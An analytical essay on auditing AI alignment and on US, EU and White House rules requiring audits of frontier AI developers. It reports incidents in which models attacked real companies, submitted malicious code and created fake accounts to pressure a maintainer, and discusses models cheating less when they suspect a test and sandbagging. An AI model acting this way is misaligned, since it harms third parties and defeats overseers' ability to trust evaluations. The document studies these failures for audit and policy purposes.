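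The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from 69% to 23%. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but it did this in only 5.5% of replays.

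Whether these models were misaligned depends on which ideal of alignment an auditor applies. They fell short of task reliability, because Anthropic did not want them to attack real companies. They did better on takeover avoidance, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic counts the behaviour as misaligned but not as a new kind of misalignment. It reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about the evidence and about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief.

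A similar incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

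UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits it has been given. This definition is hard to apply to the incidents at Anthropic, where the instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack. An auditor would have to decide what Anthropic had intended, and Großmann argued that "intention" can mean several things.

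Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Auditors can follow this rule without establishing what the model believed.

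The rule may be unfair to a model that correctly recognises a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, always after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic does not know how worrying these rates are. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better, which could be because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated.

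### What the audits before release missed

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 before its release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never covered the relevant conditions, a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Saab's engineers had at least seen the Gripen go out of control in a simulator.

The audits also failed to help the builders with a decision about training. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, rewarding it only for accepting failure. A second version, trained without these tasks, scored slightly worse in alignment tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

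After the incidents, Anthropic created a test that scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8. Anthropic might have chosen differently if it had had this test earlier, but it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents.

### Models that suspect a test

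Even an auditor who recreates the right conditions may get a misleading result if the model realises it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of situations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a fraction *r* of tests. It fails each test with probability *f*(1 − *r*). By the 3/*n* rule, *n* clean tests show only that *f*(1 − *r*) is below about 3/*n*, so *f* could be as high as about 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). With 3,000 clean tests, this upper limit is about 0.1% if the model recognises no tests and 2.5% if it recognises 96% of them. If it recognises every test, clean tests set no upper limit on *f*, however many are run.

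A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. If it has the same suspicion just as often in ordinary use, the tests may still be representative. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term evaluation invariance for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model thinks it is in a test. Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of audit transcripts they linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

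peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it often cheated on, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, it only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment. If it held generally, an audit that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate cheating by a factor of about five.

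A test that looks artificial may instead make Mythos 5 seem worse than it is, since Anthropic thinks that models are more willing to take harmful actions when they conclude that their surroundings are simulated. An auditor who hasn't measured the effect of artificial-looking tests for each model and setting doesn't know whether to adjust a result up or down.

### Models that recognise the user

A model can also behave differently because of who it thinks is asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this with Transluce, an independent AI research lab. They gave Claude the names, email addresses and backgrounds of 280 users, the way its coding tool normally does. A quarter were well-known people in AI. The others were invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

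The average differences were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, its confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 users but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

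Zhong and colleagues then tested the effect of Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Newer models rarely mention the user's identity in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

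An auditor can avoid part of this problem by not using a recognisable name. But many alignment tests use invented people and companies, and Zhong and colleagues point out that such tests may miss behaviour that depends on real ones. They think it unlikely that any company trained its models to treat particular people differently, so auditors could not have learned of this behaviour from a design document.

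Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports a disagreement about how to audit models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and took part in the study, objects that sampling random interactions doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Chiodo's method would help with failures that already occur in ordinary use, but it would not have revealed what Mythos 5 does in an impossible hacking exercise until someone gave it one.

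### What a clean result means

Anthropic made progress on biased reasoning without an agreed definition of alignment. Within weeks of disclosing the first incidents, it had described the problem, built a test for it and found a kind of training that reduces it. Auditors have also found language models that had hidden aims or engaged in sabotage, and these would have been worth finding under almost any definition of alignment.

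It is harder to say what it means when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and that an audit finds such flaws 22% of the time, as in the hardest group in AuditBench, and never accuses a harmless model. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a flaw is

0.1 × 0.78 / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

The audit has only reduced the chance from 10% to 8%. If the audit had the 58% success rate of AuditBench's best tool, the chance would fall to about 4.5%.

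Auditors can improve these numbers without much theory, by planting more varied flaws and building better tools. But the calculation applies to a real model only if its flaws are about as easy to find as the planted ones. Differential privacy doesn't require this kind of assumption, because the builder's proof limits the leakage that an audit could have missed. Auditors of language models have no such proof. They could compare their past verdicts with how the models later behaved in use, but this would take many releases, and companies change their models and training methods with each one.

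## Laws that require audits of frontier developers

Auditors who find nothing wrong with a language model cannot yet say much about whether it is safe. Lawmakers nevertheless require audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Under most of the new rules, auditors check whether the company did what it said it would do, which is easier than judging whether its models are safe.

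### The Illinois audit

The first US law to require third-party audits of AI developers is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

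- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act requires a yearly audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the section consists mostly of duties to write, publish and follow documents. For example, the company chooses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and its framework must describe how it defines them. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied". The act does not tell auditors to determine whether a model would evade control, which is close to what alignment researchers mean by takeover.

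The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, because the state makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls", including whether senior staff have the power to implement the framework. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act doesn't otherwise define "internal controls".

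One duty does concern the model itself, because the same section prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risk from a company's models. If a company says that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor has to consider whether that is true. However, the prohibition does not apply to statements that the company made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor could therefore clear a company whose model later proved dangerous, if the company had good evidence at the time. This resembles the negligence rule that Großmann recommends for judging alignment.

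A company that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework can be given a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. The act sets no penalty for a bad report, but a report that found a company ignoring its framework would give the attorney general, who alone can enforce these penalties, a reason to sue.

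### Rules in California, New York, Europe and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish frameworks, but neither requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers in both states must describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but they don't have to hire any. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

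California has started by regulating auditors. SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law does not require any company to hire these organizations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law, but the audit does not settle the case.

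A second California law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will be able to sell or conduct these audits from January 2029, and the public will be able to report auditors for misconduct.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses more on the model. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers models that pose "systemic" risks. Under the act, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose such risks. Signatories agree to test these models internally and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

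Even under the code, the developer sets the criteria for an acceptable level of risk, though it has to justify them to the European Commission's AI Office. The code also asks for a safety margin, but it does not set a figure like the 6 dB gain margin an aircraft designer might aim for, so a developer that signs the code has to propose its own.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg says the aim is to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend". This aim is close to task reliability, the ideal under which a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. The companies put their own safety controls in place and then submit them to internal and external review,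 according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026).

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have written the standards to audit. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

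| Rule | Who is audited | By whom | Criterion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue, yearly from 2028 | Independent firm the developer hires | The act's duties, including compliance with the developer's own framework | Published report with redactions; penalties up to $3 million for violations |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody has to be | – | – | Penalties for breaking other duties |
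| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies that choose an audit | Designated organisations (SB 813); registered auditors (AB 1405) | Methods each organisation proposes (SB 813); controls needed to comply with state law (AB 1405) | Courts may consider the audit; auditors can lose their status |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Tests of the model, judged by the developer's own risk criteria | The Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
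| White House accord | Six companies | External auditor each company hires | Controls and standards each company sets | Board review; no legal penalty |

### What an auditor could conclude from one clause

The Illinois act requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is one of the clauses most closely related to alignment.

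Suppose that two companies write frameworks to comply with the law. The first promises to run ten tests on each new model, each giving the model a chance to disable the software that monitors it. It also promises not to let staff use the model if the model ever tries to do so. The second company makes the same promises, but with 3,000 tests. Both companies run their tests, and neither model tries to disable the software.

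An auditor should be able to confirm from each company's logs that the tests took place, that they used the same model that staff later received, and that nobody deleted any record of a failure. Interviews should show whether the person who approved the model had the authority to reject it. The auditor could then report that both companies had complied with this part of their frameworks.

The evidence about the two models differs greatly. Three thousand independent clean tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in similar situations is below 0.1%, while ten show only that it is below about 26%. If the models recognised most of the tests as tests and behaved well for that reason, ten clean tests might set no limit on the failure rate. The act does not say how many tests are enough, so the auditor has no legal basis for failing the first company.

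The second company takes a bigger legal risk by promising more. If it ran only 2,900 of its 3,000 tests, it would have broken its own framework and could face a penalty, even though it had 290 times as much evidence as the first company. It could avoid this risk by promising fewer tests next year. The act would require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so critics could object, but an auditor would again find that it had complied.

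Compliance audits can still catch serious lapses. An auditor who knew no flight control theory could have compared Saab's procedures with its records and noticed that nobody had filed the required problem report about the Gripen's software. AI companies, too, could realistically promise good tests and then skip them under commercial pressure.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. To make this visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

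- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the company, including how it uses models internally.
- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and to examine more of its systems and processes.
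- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

They think audits of frontier AI should begin at AAL-1, and that the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Depending on the audit's level and scope, the auditor might need to interview staff and see the model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and documents about the company's decisions.

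The levels describe how much the auditor has to take on trust, not how safe the model is. Common Criteria ratings work similarly, and Infineon's flawed chips were rated EAL 5+. Even AAL-4 would rule out only deception by the company. If a model had hidden its goals from its developer, the developer could answer every question honestly and the auditor could still reach the wrong conclusion.

The Illinois audit only partly fits this scheme. It covers the company's internal controls, as an AAL-2 audit would, but the act doesn't expressly allow the auditor to test the model. It is also annual, while Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They would combine periodic deep reviews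 with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

### Disputes over access, independence and redaction

Illinois gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. A company may protect its secrets by requiring auditors to read the materials on its premises without taking notes or copies. Brundage and colleagues also accept that some information should stay on site with part of the audit team. But an auditor who cannot copy the results of 3,000 tests will have trouble recalculating the failure rate or asking a colleague to check it. The act does not say whether "materials" includes the model's weights. A company might argue that its documents are enough, and an auditor might reply that nobody can check a claim about a model's abilities without testing it.

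Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. An embedded evaluator could watch training and internal use as they happen, instead of reconstructing them once a year from documents. The French authorities' own specialists similarly followed the design of the Rafale fighter in detail. Some theoretical methods also need this access. The safety case for debate depends mostly on how the company trained the model, and the Alignment Research Center wants to record a network's structure as it forms. But evaluators who work beside the same engineers every day may find it harder to report them.

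Illinois forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. Designated organisations in California face the same limit on payment. But the company still chooses its auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want an urgent search for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

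They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law's summary on CalMatters mentions a ban only on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

Critics of the Illinois bill doubted that anyone was qualified to do the audits. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Senate Republican leader John Curran saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from becoming an auditor. Lawmakers then required auditors to be competent and to have experience with experts in frontier AI safety. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

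Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Latham & Watkins expects companies to have few auditors to choose from at first, because accountants may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Companies could use the time before 2028 to find out who can do the work, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest that they consider a trial audit (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

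The public and the state will see only a redacted version of each report. The company may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect, and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

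Some redactions are sensible, since a report might describe how to get a model to help with a weapon. But readers could need the same details to judge the audit. If companies removed the number of tests from their reports, readers couldn't tell a company that ran ten tests from one that ran 3,000. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Under the White House accord, boards are to review the auditors' reports independently, according to The Hitavada.

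### Should the law contain technical definitions?

Linero's objection is also an argument for putting more technical detail into the law. If a law specified a minimum number of independent tests for each risk, and how to report whether the model recognised them as tests, two auditors would be more likely to reach the same conclusion. The public could compare companies, and a court could more easily decide whether one had broken the rules. Companies would also lose the incentive to promise less, because they could no longer choose the number of tests themselves.

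The Illinois, California and New York laws already share one technical definition, a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is easy to check from training records. But the threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. Suppose that training becomes twice as efficient every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in three years. It would be just as capable, but it would fall outside the state laws while remaining above the EU's threshold.

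A legislature could correct an outdated number, but this may take years, and companies will have organised their work around the old one. A poor measure of safety would be worse than a poor threshold for coverage, because developers would train their models to score well on the measure. For example, New York City's hiring law uses a ratio based on the median score, which is easy to calculate but can miss unfair treatment of the best applicants.

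A definition can also be precise but impossible to check. The state laws cover "material" risks of catastrophe without saying how likely a material risk is. A legislature could set the threshold at a chance of more than 1 in 10,000 per year for each model. By the 3/*n* rule, an auditor relying on records of similar models would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe to show that the risk was lower. Estimating the risk from a model's weights would require methods that so far work mainly on small networks with random weights. Until theorists develop better methods, the threshold would make audits look more rigorous than they are.

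As a compromise, SB 813 puts the process for choosing standards into law, but not the standards themselves. The state agency must regularly review its criteria and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Each designated organisation must report its methods every year, which would let people compare several measures before any became compulsory. Brundage and colleagues propose going further with an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees auditors of listed companies in the US. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

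The need for a better criterion will become more urgent if regulators gain the power to block models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation program for advanced AI. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would have to decide whether the model was too dangerous, not just whether the company had followed its own framework. A company that disagreed would want to know what standard the regulator had used.

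### How alignment theory could enter the rules

These rules reflect some of the concerns of alignment theory, but none relies on a theorem about alignment or requires a proof that a model is safe. Under the EU code, developers should consider tendencies such as misalignment with human intent, and should reduce the risk of models deliberately underperforming in tests. The code does not define intent, so an evaluator would face the ambiguity that Großmann describes.

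Illinois comes closer to a definition in its incident-reporting rules. A company must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The rule covers something like the scheming that theorists worry about, but only after someone has noticed it. The attacks on real companies by Claude models would probably not have met this part of the definition, because Anthropic found no attempts to evade its oversight.

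The Illinois audits could still use alignment theory under the current law. A developer could commit in its framework to deploying an agent only with a machine-checked proof that the agent will never send files outside the company. The act would then require the developer to keep that commitment, and the auditor would have to check that every deployed agent came with a valid proof. The auditor could not apply this criterion unless the developer had first chosen it.
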